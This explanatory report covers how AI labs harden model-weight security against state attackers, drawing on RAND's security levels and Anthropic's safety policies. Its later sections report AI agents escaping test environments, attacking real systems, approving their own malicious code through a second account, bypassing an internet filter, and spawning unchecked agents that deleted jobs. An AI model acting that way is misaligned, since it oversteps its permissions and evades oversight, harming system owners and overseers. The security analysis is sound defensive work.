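# How long it takes an AI lab to go from startup-grade security to resisting state attackers

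## What must change for an AI lab to withstand a state attacker?

Most AI labs began with the security of a typical young software company: rented cloud servers, logins protected by a password and a phone code, and perhaps one security engineer. Some now hold models that foreign governments have reason to steal. The time a lab needs to build defences that could stop a foreign intelligence service depends first on what it has to change.

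A thief would be after the model's weights, the numbers that are adjusted during training on an enormous quantity of text and other data until the model performs well. The files that hold them can run to terabytes. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those costs but still needs computing power to run the model, which RAND priced at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). He also needs the architecture, the layout of the calculation that uses the weights, which he may be able to infer from the files.

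A lab cannot recall a stolen copy of a model's weights. While the model runs on the lab's own machines, the lab can watch what customers ask, block dangerous requests and close accounts, but it can do none of this with a copy running on someone else's machines. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that a stolen research idea helps only someone with the chips, data and engineers to act on it, while stolen weights give "immediate, deployable capability". NTIA, the US agency for telecommunications policy, treats a model's size as an important factor in whether takedown requests can limit the spread of its weights, since people who run large models are more likely to use commercial data centres. An intelligence service with its own data centre would ignore such a request. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a model that ranked among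 the most capable of its time, and arguably two, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024.

### Five kinds of attacker and five levels of protection

RAND sorted attackers by resources and skill into five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5. It then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by which of these attackers a system at each level would probably stop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted both scales unchanged in 2026.

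| Attacker | People and time | Budget up to | What they start with | Matching level, in RAND's words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with some professional skill, several days | $1,000 | Nothing | SL1: "can likely thwart amateur attempts" |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One broadly capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Personal attack tools, no access to the lab | SL2: "can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts" of moderate effort or without a chosen target |
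| OC3: criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; an insider has less money and skill but real access | SL3: "can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats" |
| OC4: standard operations by leading state groups | 100 people from several professions, a year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, means of intercepting communications | SL4: "can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions" |
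| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5: "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations" by the top such institutions |

Attackers' budgets rise unevenly. An OC5 operation has 100 times the budget of an OC4 operation and 100,000 times that of the lone professional SL2 is meant to stop.

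"Resisting state attackers" can mean SL4 or SL5, and the same states are often behind both levels of attack. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can mount OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, while OC5 covers the handful of operations that matter most to them. To know which level it needs, a lab therefore has to guess how badly some government wants its model. If the model becomes a higher priority for that government, SL4 may stop being enough even though nothing in the lab has changed. RAND also assumes that the attacker is a foreign state that wants to steal quietly. A lab whose own government spies on domestic companies has a significantly harder job.

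For SL1 to SL4, RAND writes that a system "can likely thwart" the attacker. For SL5, it says only that a system could plausibly be claimed to thwart most operations. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first set of requirements for that level, describes a posture that "could plausibly thwart top-priority operations". This wording omits both "claimed" and "most", which makes it a stronger claim. RAND's wording is safer, because no lab can rehearse against a billion-dollar operation whose methods are years ahead of anything public.

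RAND listed 38 ways of getting at weights and, with the help of outside experts, estimated how likely each category of attacker would be to succeed with each one against an average technology company with SL1 defences. Success means getting closer to the weights, not necessarily reaching them. A protective measure belongs to the lowest level whose attacker has more than a 20 per cent chance of succeeding with the method it guards against. For example, RAND gives OC1 and OC2 at most a 20 per cent chance of bribing or persuading an employee to help, and OC3 a 60 to 80 per cent chance, so defences against disloyal staff begin at SL3. Planting a trained candidate among the lab's job applicants is unlikely to work for OC3, but a standard state operation has a 40 to 60 per cent chance and a top-priority one more than 80. Eight of the 38 methods are similarly feasible for states and hardly anyone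 else. These figures are rounded expert opinions, and the experts disagreed most about states, so the boundary between SL4 and SL5 is less certain than the numbering suggests.

### Startup-grade security

SL1 and SL2 describe what a competent young software company does, or should do. At SL1 the weights sit mainly in the data centres of a standard cloud provider, which supplies the guards and locks. The lab encrypts the files as best it can, limits access to the relevant groups of employees and logs which account opened the weights. Staff log in with a password and a second factor, usually a text message or an app. The IT team installs software updates within two weeks, or a month in hard cases. The security team, which may be one person, checks the system for flaws at least once a year.

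At SL2 the lab stores the weights only on servers, not on laptops. It encrypts them more strongly and keeps the decryption keys in a dedicated management system. Anyone who accesses the weights needs a physical security key. The lab installs security updates within seven days on personal devices and within 21 days on production systems. An accredited outside firm tries to break in, qualified people are on call around the clock, and the security team sends employees fake phishing emails to see who clicks. A lab can buy most of these protections or turn them on in existing systems.

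SL2 leaves out insider threats, which RAND counts among the biggest risks for a system at this level. SL2 also allows several copies of the weights on the company's network, as long as each gets the same protection.

Moving from SL1 to SL4 also involves zero trust, a design in which the system checks every request, wherever in the network it comes from. In older designs, a login is trusted simply because it comes from inside the office network, so an attacker who takes over one office computer gains the same trust. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, grades organisations on zero trust in four stages (Traditional, Initial, Advanced, Optimal), and RAND assigns one stage to each level from SL1 to SL4.

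### What SL3, SL4 and SL5 add

At SL3 the lab must assume that the attacker may already have an employee's login, know of an unpublished software flaw, or be an employee himself. The lab therefore runs background checks on all employees and screens those with access to the weights every six months. Two people must approve any change to sensitive code. RAND also suggests caps on access: 100 people may run their own code on the weights through a restricted channel, 50 may work with them directly on isolated machines, and 20 may make copies. The security team grows to two dozen people or 5 per cent of headcount, whichever is larger.

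The bigger change at SL3 is to the interfaces through which researchers use the weights. Up to SL2, a researcher with permission can open the files, and so can copy them. At SL3, nobody outside an isolated room can read the weights directly. Researchers can work through narrow functions that the security team has vetted, such as one that takes text in and gives text out. Vetting is difficult because a function that returns a single weight on request looks harmless but could leak the whole model if someone called it a trillion times. Alternatively, researchers can run any code on a server that strictly limits how much data leaves it. RAND's example limit is 400 kilobytes an hour, at which a one-terabyte model would take about 285 years to copy out. The real margin is smaller, because a thief can store each weight in 4 bits with little loss, and a quarter of the weights might already be dangerous.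 RAND therefore advises treating the model as at least ten times smaller than it is. Many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging and for studying a model's inner workings, need full access to the weights and fit none of these arrangements, so a lab that adopts SL3 has to change how its researchers work.

SL3 also introduces independent security layers. A layer counts as independent if the lab believes it would hold even after an attacker had defeated all the others. Testers attack each layer separately and fail the whole system if any layer fails. The layers protect against zero-days, which are software flaws that the maker does not yet know about. An attacker with one zero-day gets through one layer. The number of layers rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5, in line with the number of zero-days the attacker probably has.

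At SL4, the lab relies on hardware to guarantee security at the critical points, on the premise that software no longer can. It keeps the weights in a setup that is physically separate from everything else, with a few defined connections handled by chips that cannot run arbitrary code. Phones and laptops are not allowed inside. Confidential computing protects the weights in use by shielding them from the machine's own operator while the chip processes them. The lab allows only approved programs, and RAND doubts that the popular machine-learning platforms would pass a strict review. The security team grows to about 100 people, at least ten of whom have hands-on experience of state-grade hacking groups, and it can veto product decisions. RAND suspects that no standard cloud service could host such a setup.

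SL4 cuts into a lab's business by extending the output limit to every connection and enforcing it in hardware, for instance with low-bandwidth cables. RAND's tentative ceiling is 5 per cent of the size of the weights per year. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 1.6 kilobytes a second. At four characters to a token, the whole setup could produce some 400 tokens a second, enough for perhaps a dozen or two simultaneous answers. Larger models get a proportionally larger allowance, and a lab can run several setups, each with its own copy of the weights. RAND says the threshold needs more research, and the experts it consulted disagreed about whether such limits are compatible with legitimate use.

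At SL5, the lab keeps the weights on air-gapped machines, which have no physical connection to any outside network. Armed guards protect the site, nobody works on the system alone, and several people must approve any data that leaves. The lab obtains mathematical proofs that its critical hardware behaves as designed. It builds its own software or gets it from an extremely reliable source, since an air gap does not stop malicious code that arrives with a supplier's product. Overall, the protection must be equivalent to what the US government requires for Top Secret intelligence.

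Labs need to serve customers, which a model behind an air gap cannot do. For models that serve customers, RAND proposes a sealed, tamper-proof device that holds the weights and runs the model but has no function for releasing the weights. Certificate authorities, the companies that vouch for websites' identities, already guard their secret keys in comparable devices. RAND knew of no version for AI models, which is partly why it concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably take help from the national security community. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* likewise states that current best practice at frontier labs falls short of SL5. The SL5 Task Force brings labs, data-centre operators and security specialists together to work out how to get there.

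### Settings, rebuilds and things nobody sells yet

For a schedule, the most important difference between measures is the kind of work each involves, which a list by security level doesn't show. The main measures are sorted below by kind of work.

| Level | Settings and rules to change | Systems to rebuild | Things that do not exist or need building from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 and SL2 | Multifactor login, faster updates, staff training, weights off laptops | Storage and tracking for all copies of the weights | None |
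| SL3 | Background checks, two-person approval, caps on access | Research tools that work without reading the weights; dedicated servers; two independent layers | Interfaces that let researchers work within a small data allowance |
| SL4 | Phone bans, a 24-hour wait before sensitive code changes, a security veto | Physically separate storage, hardware limits on output, stripped-down software, four layers | Confidential computing that withstands physical attack; audited graphics chips and network cards |
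| SL5 | No lone access, no recovery of lost keys, no exceptions during outages | Isolated networks for training and research, rooms of Top Secret grade, eight layers | Sealed devices that run a model without releasing it; formally verified hardware |

A lab can change a setting about as fast as it can write the rule and persuade people to follow it. Rebuilding is slower because it is usually a retrofit, in which engineers add protection to systems already in use. They have to replace the storage and research tools while researchers keep training models on them and customers keep sending requests. If a measure needs a building or chip that does not yet exist, the schedule depends on its lead time, the time from deciding on a step to having it in use. Adding engineers at the lab does little to shorten the wait for a chip maker.

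Going from SL2 to SL3 mostly requires rules and software, which the lab controls. At SL4 the lab begins to need floor space and components from other companies, and at SL5 it needs at least one product that nobody had made when RAND wrote its report.

### Why the levels accumulate and one bad copy spoils the rest

Each level's benchmark includes every measure from the levels below, because RAND defined each category of attacker as having all the abilities of the weaker ones. A state team of a thousand specialists can also guess a password or send a phishing email, and will if that is the easiest way in. Strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another, because the attack methods are largely separate routes to the same files. Strong encryption, for example, does not protect against an employee who is being blackmailed. RAND therefore advises labs to finish one level properly before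 spending heavily on the next, but to start the slowest measures of the higher levels early if they are in a hurry.

The same reasoning applies to copies. A lab normally holds its model in several places: where it trains the model, where researchers experiment on it, where its own staff use it and where it serves customers. Sometimes there is another copy at an outside organisation that runs the model on its own premises. If the copy that serves customers has SL4 protection and a researcher's copy has SL2, a thief takes the researcher's copy. The protection of the model as a whole is simply the minimum over all its copies:

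$$\text{SL}(\text{model}) = \min_i \, \text{SL}(\text{copy}_i)$$

RAND lists targeting less secure copies of a model's weights as a separate attack method. Lisa Thiergart said in her talk *Security* that labs sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops. Any serious upgrade therefore starts with an inventory. The lab has to find every copy and protect or delete it, and the model reaches the target security level only when the last remaining copy does.

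### When the clock starts and stops

Estimates of how long the transition takes can differ by years merely because people count from different days. The most useful starting point is the day a lab's leadership decides to reach a named security level and commits money to it, rather than the day it publishes an intention without a budget. The time needed also depends on the lab's security on that day, since a lab that already has SL3 interfaces has much less to rebuild.

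An AI lab has reached a security level when its protections work, cover every copy of the model weights and have survived a test. It doesn't need a certificate. At SL4, RAND asks for the controls in a demanding US government standard for cloud services but not the certification, and at SL5 it asks for protection equivalent to Top Secret without government accreditation. To test its protections, an SL4 lab runs software inside the protected setup that keeps trying to copy itself out, has a team search for exit routes from within, and hires outside attackers with a record against foreign intelligence services. When they get through a layer, the lab has to repair it and test again, and that time counts toward the total. At SL5, the attackers are so capable that even a clean test result can't prove much, so the lab is finished when assessors who know how states operate would find its claim to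 SL5 defensible.

The SL5 Task Force wants US labs to be able to activate SL5 within three to six months of choosing to do so. It calls this "optionality", which means preparing the slow steps in advance so that a lab can move to the higher level quickly if the need arises. The three to six months begin only after the lab has found the buildings, hardware and people, so they exclude most of the work of getting from startup-grade security to SL5.

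## How secure are AI labs now, and how fast did they get there?

No AI lab publishes a rating of itself on RAND's scale. Doing so would help thieves choose their methods, and outsiders could not check the rating. The evidence consists of informed guesses by people who know the labs' security teams, and dated documents from Anthropic, the only lab that has published enough of them to show how fast its security improved.

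### Two guesses, fifteen months apart

In a February 2024 talk, published that year as *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish put most labs somewhere between SL2 and SL3. Ladish had worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022 and then ran Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could misuse AI. He thought labs were fairly safe from opportunists, not fully safe from well-resourced criminals, and vulnerable to even a moderately resourced state operation. He called this an "informed guess" and expected security to vary quite a bit between companies.

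The hacking group Lapsus$, which Ladish described as not far from a gang of teenagers, illustrates the difference between SL2 and SL3. In 2022 it stole source code, information about graphics cards and 71,000 employee usernames and passwords from the chip maker Nvidia. It got in by deceiving people and then moved from one system to the next, all without needing a zero-day. It also broke into Microsoft and into Okta, a company that handles logins for other businesses. SL3 defences should stop such a group, but Ladish estimates that most labs could not count on doing so.

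In May 2025 Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, estimated in *Security* that most of the leading labs were just finishing SL2 and "getting solidly to SL3". She thought a few of the most advanced might have started on some SL4 measures, while others were at a much lower level. She also mentioned that an engineer had taken more than 500 documents about chip design from Google, which most people in the field regard as a leader in security.

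These estimates differ by perhaps half a level, but they don't show how fast the labs' security improved, because they came from different people, neither of whom rated the labs one by one or said which of RAND's measures the labs had in place. Both were urging labs and governments to do more about security, so a low rating suited their argument. Still, neither thought any lab had reached SL4.

Anthropic gave a more recent assessment in its Risk Report of 14 August 2026. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document, Anthropic says its protections do not cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers who combine several new zero-days, and that no leading AI developer currently meets that standard. If Anthropic is right, every leading lab is still below SL4.

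Anthropic's statement about its own security deserves more weight than its statement about other labs. It knows its own defences and gains nothing by admitting a weakness in them. It cannot inspect those of OpenAI, Google or Meta, and it has an obvious motive to believe that its rivals share its weakness.

### Anthropic's twenty months

Ladish recalls that in 2022 he and Ben Mann were the only members of Anthropic's security team, both part time. By February 2024 the team had a few dozen people, led by Jason Clinton, who had long experience at Google, and Anthropic planned to double its size soon.

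Between those dates, on 19 September 2023, Anthropic's (2023) first Responsible Scaling Policy took effect. In it, the company publicly promised to match a model's protections to how dangerous the model is. The policy uses AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are easy to confuse with RAND's security levels. An ASL sets out the protections a model needs once it can do certain dangerous things.

Anthropic kept its models under ASL-2 until the spring of 2025. That meant protecting the weights against opportunistic theft, roughly what RAND expects at SL2. ASL-3 applies to models that could significantly help someone with basic scientific training to obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It has two parts, one covering what users can get the model to tell them and the other covering theft of the weights.

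After launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic decided to apply its stricter ASL-3 protections to its next top model, whether or not that model needed them, so that it could have them ready early and learn from running them. It activated them with Claude Opus 4. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) dates the announcement to 22 May 2025.

| Date | Step | Months after the first policy |
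|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Two part-time security staff | Before it |
| 19 September 2023 | First Responsible Scaling Policy takes effect | 0 |
| February 2024 | A few dozen security staff | 5 |
| 22 May 2025 | ASL-3 protections activated | 20 |
| 14 August 2026 | Risk Report still excludes targeted state attacks | 35 |
| 1 July 2027 | Target date for a broad round of further hardening | 45 |

The move from ASL-2 to ASL-3 therefore took 20 months from the first policy. Counting from 2022, when two part-timers handled security, it took 29 to 41 months, depending on the starting month. The 20 months cover only the upgrade, while the longer range includes building a security team from almost nothing, which a very young lab would also have to do.

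Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 new controls. To access the weights, an employee must now present a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. Permission then expires automatically. Company devices run only approved programs. Changes to sensitive code require extra reviews and a cryptographic signature, and Claude checks routine changes to avoid slowing engineers down too much. The company also set up decoy systems to expose intruders.

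Most of this follows existing practice at other security-conscious companies. Anthropic regarded only one of the main controls, the limits on outgoing data, as more experimental. These limits were still preliminary when the company activated the standard in May 2025. Anthropic expected to tighten them "over time" until a thief could hardly copy out a model before someone noticed. To build them, Anthropic had already had to find out which data was leaving its systems and why.

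Anthropic spent the 20 months mostly on measures that engineers knew how to build, plus a first attempt at output limits. It did not have to wait for a new building or a new kind of chip.

The work was also unfinished, so twenty months is a minimum. Anthropic wrote that its first implementation would "almost certainly not be perfect" and listed the remaining work, including on exceptions and bypasses that let people get around some controls. Outside auditors had found ways to improve the initial design, and penetration testers were to keep probing the result.

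A later discovery showed that a standard Anthropic counted as active had a gap for eleven months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the filters against biological weapons did not run on some traffic from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed them, until April 2026. The traffic came from about 50,000 contractors who rate the model's answers and had been vetted only by the contracting firms. As rud.is explains, the switch that turned the filters off also turned off the record of what they would have caught. Anthropic later searched the saved conversations and found no worrying misuse. The gap was in protection against misuse, not theft.

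### The attackers that ASL-3 leaves out

The security half of ASL-3 is meant to protect against politically motivated hackers, criminal gangs, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and ordinary employees. It also covers state-sponsored programmes that attack widely without a particular target. It excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, either with new chains of attacks or through a compromised employee. It also excludes about ten non-state groups with comparable resources.

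Anthropic justified the exclusion by saying it expected testing to confirm that a model at this level would not meaningfully increase a state's ability to do harm. This is plausible for weapons, since a government with its own laboratories needs little help from a chatbot. But the argument doesn't cover a government that would steal the model for its economic value or to speed up its own AI research.

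ASL-3 covers employees who have no access to the systems that process the weights, but not those who have permanent access or can request it temporarily. RAND's SL3 should probably stop these insiders too, so a lab could fully meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3.

A second sign of that gap concerns the restricted research interfaces that SL3 requires. In February 2026, nine months after activating ASL-3, Anthropic listed as a possible research project a pilot in which all work with its models, including internal research and training, would go through controlled interfaces instead of the raw weights. It chose two other projects, according to its *Previous goals* (2026). The pilot would have gone further than SL3 strictly requires, but Anthropic would have had less reason to propose it if most of its research already worked this way.

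In May 2025, 5.2 per cent of Anthropic's employees worked in security or "security-adjacent" roles. Counting the adjacent roles, that is just above both the 5 per cent that RAND suggests for SL3 and the bottom of Anthropic's own expected range of 5 to 10 per cent.

The standard may also have changed during the 20 months between Anthropic's first promise of a higher standard and its announcement that it had complied. The wording it met comes from version 2.2 of its policy, which took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the announcement.

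In 2026, Anthropic said that implementing ASL-3 had proved feasible and that it had been improving the protections since. The August 2026 Risk Report lists ten controls on the weights. Eight of them, including two-party approval, output limits and approved-programs lists, were already in the May 2025 report. One addition is a rule that the most privileged accounts must log in again every hour. Anthropic blacked out its caveats on six of the ten, so outsiders can't tell how much stronger the old controls have become. After almost 15 months, the company still excluded the same kinds of attacker from the scope of its protections.

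In April 2026, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic, who were much less capable than a spy agency, used a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain an access key. The key let them use several models, including the unreleased Mythos Preview, for about two weeks before Anthropic noticed. Anthropic shut them out within 90 minutes of learning about it, and they never reached the weights.

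### What Anthropic has promised for 2027

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, covers the AI Safety Levels (ASLs) in an appendix and gives full chapters to Risk Reports and to a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals with dates. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that these are "public goals" and not commitments. Anthropic says the roadmap may change, but that it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it can't meet it.

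The goals that bear on theft stood as follows on 19 October 2026.

| Goal | Target date | State in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose and start one to three ambitious security research projects | 1 April 2026 | Done by 2 April |
| List the parts, costs and timelines of a research environment under extreme security | 15 May 2026, later 30 September | Broadly done, without matching physical security |
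| Build a prototype that checks whether outputs come from the right weights | 30 September 2026 | Done |
| Keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for threats | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Open, and wider since October |

The July 2027 goal comes closest to a general upgrade. Anthropic (2026) calls it "leveling up across the board" and describes it as a major hardening of its internal systems against attempts to compromise weights and training. It lists improvements but doesn't tie the goal to a security level or name a kind of attacker the improvements should stop. In October Anthropic added the physical security of data centres and the security of its computing platforms to the goal, because it had begun to build its own sites and run more machines directly. If Anthropic meets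 every deadline, it will be better defended in mid-2027, but it will still have published no claim that it can withstand a state attacker.

The second row of the table contains the most useful evidence about speed. On 2 April 2026 Anthropic gave itself about six weeks to list what an extremely secure research environment would need and what it would cost. In May it moved the deadline to the end of September, so the work took six months. Anthropic delayed the work because it needed the staff for general hardening, which it judged would bring more safety sooner. Preparing for SL5 therefore competes with finishing SL3 for the same security engineers.

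When it moved the deadline, Anthropic added that early discussions had made it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built a prototype and run workloads in it to measure how much the restrictions reduced productivity. It had also begun adding some of the controls on its list to its real systems. It planned to run models for users in isolated environments "in the near future" but gave no date.

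Those statements are compatible because running a finished model only requires requests to go in and answers to come out. That is much easier to isolate than research, where people constantly move code and data around. The prototype also left out most of the physical protection, which Anthropic put aside in favour of other work. It provides evidence about how isolation affects a researcher's working day, but little about guards, locked rooms or how long they take to put in place.

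The goal for January 2027 responds to a weakness that the Risk Report describes. An employee gave an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, an open-ended job on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused it to start more agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted many other jobs. Automated monitoring covered neither the employee's AI use nor the agents, so the company learned of the problem from the damage. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the agents. But in August its monitoring still didn't cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters, and a patient thief with an employee's login would look for those gaps.

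### What the other labs have put in writing

OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within a few months of Anthropic's first policy. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo compared the security promises in version 2 of each with the RAND scale, which he helped write. DeepMind planned to raise its security to SL2 for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. Nevo found no concrete security measures, benchmarks or processes in OpenAI's commitments for models that significantly increase the likelihood of biological or chemical terrorism.

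Nevo was arguing for a large government programme, so he had a reason to pick out the weakest promises. More importantly, a plan sets only a minimum. Google has defended itself against capable hackers for many years, and its actual protection may be well above what DeepMind has put in writing. OpenAI might also do a great deal without promising anything specific. But the documents show that neither company had publicly committed to reaching even SL3 by the time its models became dangerous, whereas Anthropic had committed to defending against a defined set of attackers when its models reached a defined capability.

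Meta has published the weights of many of its models for anyone to download, so theft is a concern only for the models it keeps private. Ladish's group removed the safety training from one of the published models, Llama 2, for a few hundred dollars, to demonstrate what a thief could do with a stronger model.

Commercial incentives may explain why the estimates cluster around SL3. Ladish thought that companies' own interests might take them to SL3, and some of them to SL4, but very probably not to SL5. Nevo gives two reasons. A lab bears only part of the harm if a foreign power steals or tampers with its model, and a lab that spends heavily on security falls behind competitors that don't. If this is right, the pace so far is weak evidence of how fast a lab could move under orders or with public money. Another possible explanation is that SL4 takes longer because it needs hardware and premises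 that SL3 does not. Anthropic's record is consistent with both explanations, since it has been working on the next step for little more than a year.

### Tightening in weeks

In the summer of 2026 labs showed that they can also make changes very quickly, in response to incidents involving their own models. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models (*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems because an outside company had misconfigured the test environment.

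The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported a further case on 4 August. It had deliberately given the models internet access and removed their usual safeguards. According to rud.is, the institute ran one challenge 122 times in late July, and in ten runs a model acted against real targets. There were 19 such actions in total, of which Claude Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious one, the model tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and used a second account to approve its own change.

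OpenAI reacted first with its next model, GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported on 14 August that OpenAI was slowing the release because it could not rule out critical hacking ability. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) reported that the company had also paused internal work with Astra that did not meet strengthened controls. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it then stopped for two weeks part of its reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic halted outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

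A lab can stop a training run, cancel a test or cut a connection in days because it can act on its own authority, without a supplier, a building permit or a security clearance. It can also decide for itself when to restart.

The measures also address a danger other than theft. They are meant to stop a model from reaching outside its system, whereas defending weights against a state means keeping out people who may use unpublished software flaws, a bribed employee or a doctored chip. During a pause, the weights stay on the same machines and the same employees can request access to them. The labs did not store their weights in the test environments where the models misbehaved, so repairing those environments does little to hinder a thief.

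Some controls protect against both people and AI models. A cap on outgoing data slows a thief or a model trying to copy itself out, and better monitoring can catch both a disloyal employee and a misbehaving agent. But all the hacking incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating occurred on a channel where its automated monitor sampled only 0.2 per cent of the traffic.

The quick controls did not always hold even against the labs' own models. The Press Trust of India (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* that on 20 September an OpenAI agent in a training run got past a filter on internet addresses and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. It had tightened its controls only weeks before, and the agent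 found the gap without outside help.

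## How long do published estimates say it will take?

No lab has publicly shown that it can withstand a state attacker, so nobody has measured how long the whole transition takes. Published estimates range from "today" to about five years. Nearly all of them are for SL5, and none is for SL4, the first level that counts as resisting a state.

The estimates vary widely, mostly because they measure different things. Some are predictions of how long the work would take, while others are deadlines based on when labs were expected to need the protection. Several figures cover only the preparation for SL5, and the shortest excludes model training.

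### Where "five years" comes from

The most often repeated figure comes from RAND's May 2024 report. In the summary, RAND warned that developing and deploying the measures needed against the most capable attackers "may take significant time (e.g., five years)". In the conclusion, it wrote only that some of the efforts may require years. It did not explain in either place how it arrived at five years or when the five years would start.

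RAND gave five years as an example ("e.g.") of a long time, without a range or a probability. It also doubted that anyone would do the work unless somebody asked for it, so the five years begin when a lab or a government starts the work. They would end in May 2029 if counted from the report's publication, or in March 2030 if counted from March 2025, when the SL5 Task Force started.

Sources that repeated RAND's five-year figure dropped some of its qualifications. Ladish used it in February 2024, three months before the full report, when RAND had published only a ten-page interim version. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, he says that some of the necessary research and development might take "as long as five years". This treated RAND's example as an upper limit and left out the time needed to install the results. Ladish added that he didn't know enough to judge the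 figure and would love it to be wrong. An automatic summary under the published talk then applied the figure to all of SL5. SecurityWeek's *AI Weights*, which draws on a conversation with two of RAND's authors, dropped the "e.g." and said the necessary measures "could take five years to implement".

The "five years" that appears in several places is therefore a single estimate, though it may still be about right. RAND's examples of slow work were physical output limits, sealed devices for running models, and isolated networks for training and research. RAND says it avoided solutions that need novel research or might prove impossible, and Ladish also thought the problem required no new fundamental science. On this view, the five years are for engineering, manufacturing and installation, which people can plan more reliably than discoveries.

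### What RAND thought a lab could do in a year

RAND also gave a shorter figure, which gets less attention. It listed eight urgent priorities for labs and judged most of them "feasible to achieve within about a year", provided the lab made them a priority. The lab should:

- write a security plan aimed at theft of the weights
- keep copies in fewer places
- give fewer people access
- harden the interfaces through which people use the weights
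- set up a programme against disloyal insiders
- build several layers of defence
- hire outside testers who imitate realistic attackers
- adopt confidential computing, which RAND considered harder than the rest

Most of these are central to SL3, and confidential computing belongs to SL4. A lab that completed the list would probably have done much of the difficult work of reaching SL3, but it would still need dozens of less prominent measures.

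Anthropic's record is a rough check on RAND's forecast. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections about a year after RAND published the list, but it had promised a stricter standard eight months before RAND's report. In February 2026, 21 months after the list, it was still only considering a pilot of controlled interfaces. Either controlled interfaces take longer than a year or Anthropic put other work first. RAND's proviso makes its forecast hard to refute, because a lab that misses the date may not have tried hard enough.

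Nevo, the lead author of RAND's report, explained why access is so hard to restrict in an August 2024 interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. Even at the labs that took security most seriously, he said, hundreds of people had access to the weights. He asked listeners to imagine a chief executive who is 98 per cent sure of each of 50 employees. If the employees act independently, the chance that none of them leaks the weights is

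$$P(\text{no leak}) = 0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$$

A leak is therefore more likely than not, even though the chief executive trusts them all. With 200 people, the chance of no leak falls below 2 per cent. The result depends heavily on the assumed level of trust. At 99.9 per cent per person, 50 people would have a 95 per cent chance of keeping the secret. Nobody knows the true figure for a lab's staff, so the calculation is a better guide to the direction of the risk than to its size.

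A lab cannot act on this simply by cutting off people's access to the weights. Nevo accepted that developers, infrastructure engineers and researchers who study the inner workings of models need the weights for their jobs, so the lab first has to build the restricted interfaces of SL3. RAND didn't say whether it meant a year for each priority or a year for the whole list, and the difference matters because these two priorities depend on each other.

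Confidential computing has developed more slowly than its supporters hoped. In mid-2024, RAND reported that its experts overwhelmingly agreed labs should adopt it, and called it feasible in the near term but not yet ready for production. Nevo said in the interview that the first graphics chip to support it was "not really ready for prime time", and that its maker had not designed it to withstand physical attacks. In March 2026, 22 months after RAND's report, Thiergart and colleagues wrote that makers of commercial AI chips still excluded physical attacks from the threats they design against.

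RAND comes closest to estimating how long it takes to move up several security levels. It gives advice to labs that must achieve them "in a short time span (e.g., a few years)", so it evidently considered a few years fast.

### Deadlines set by the progress of AI

In her May 2025 talk *Security*, Thiergart said the SL5 Task Force, then about 40 people, wanted US labs to have the option of deploying SL5 within three years, and preferably sooner. But she thought the work "needs to happen in one to two years".

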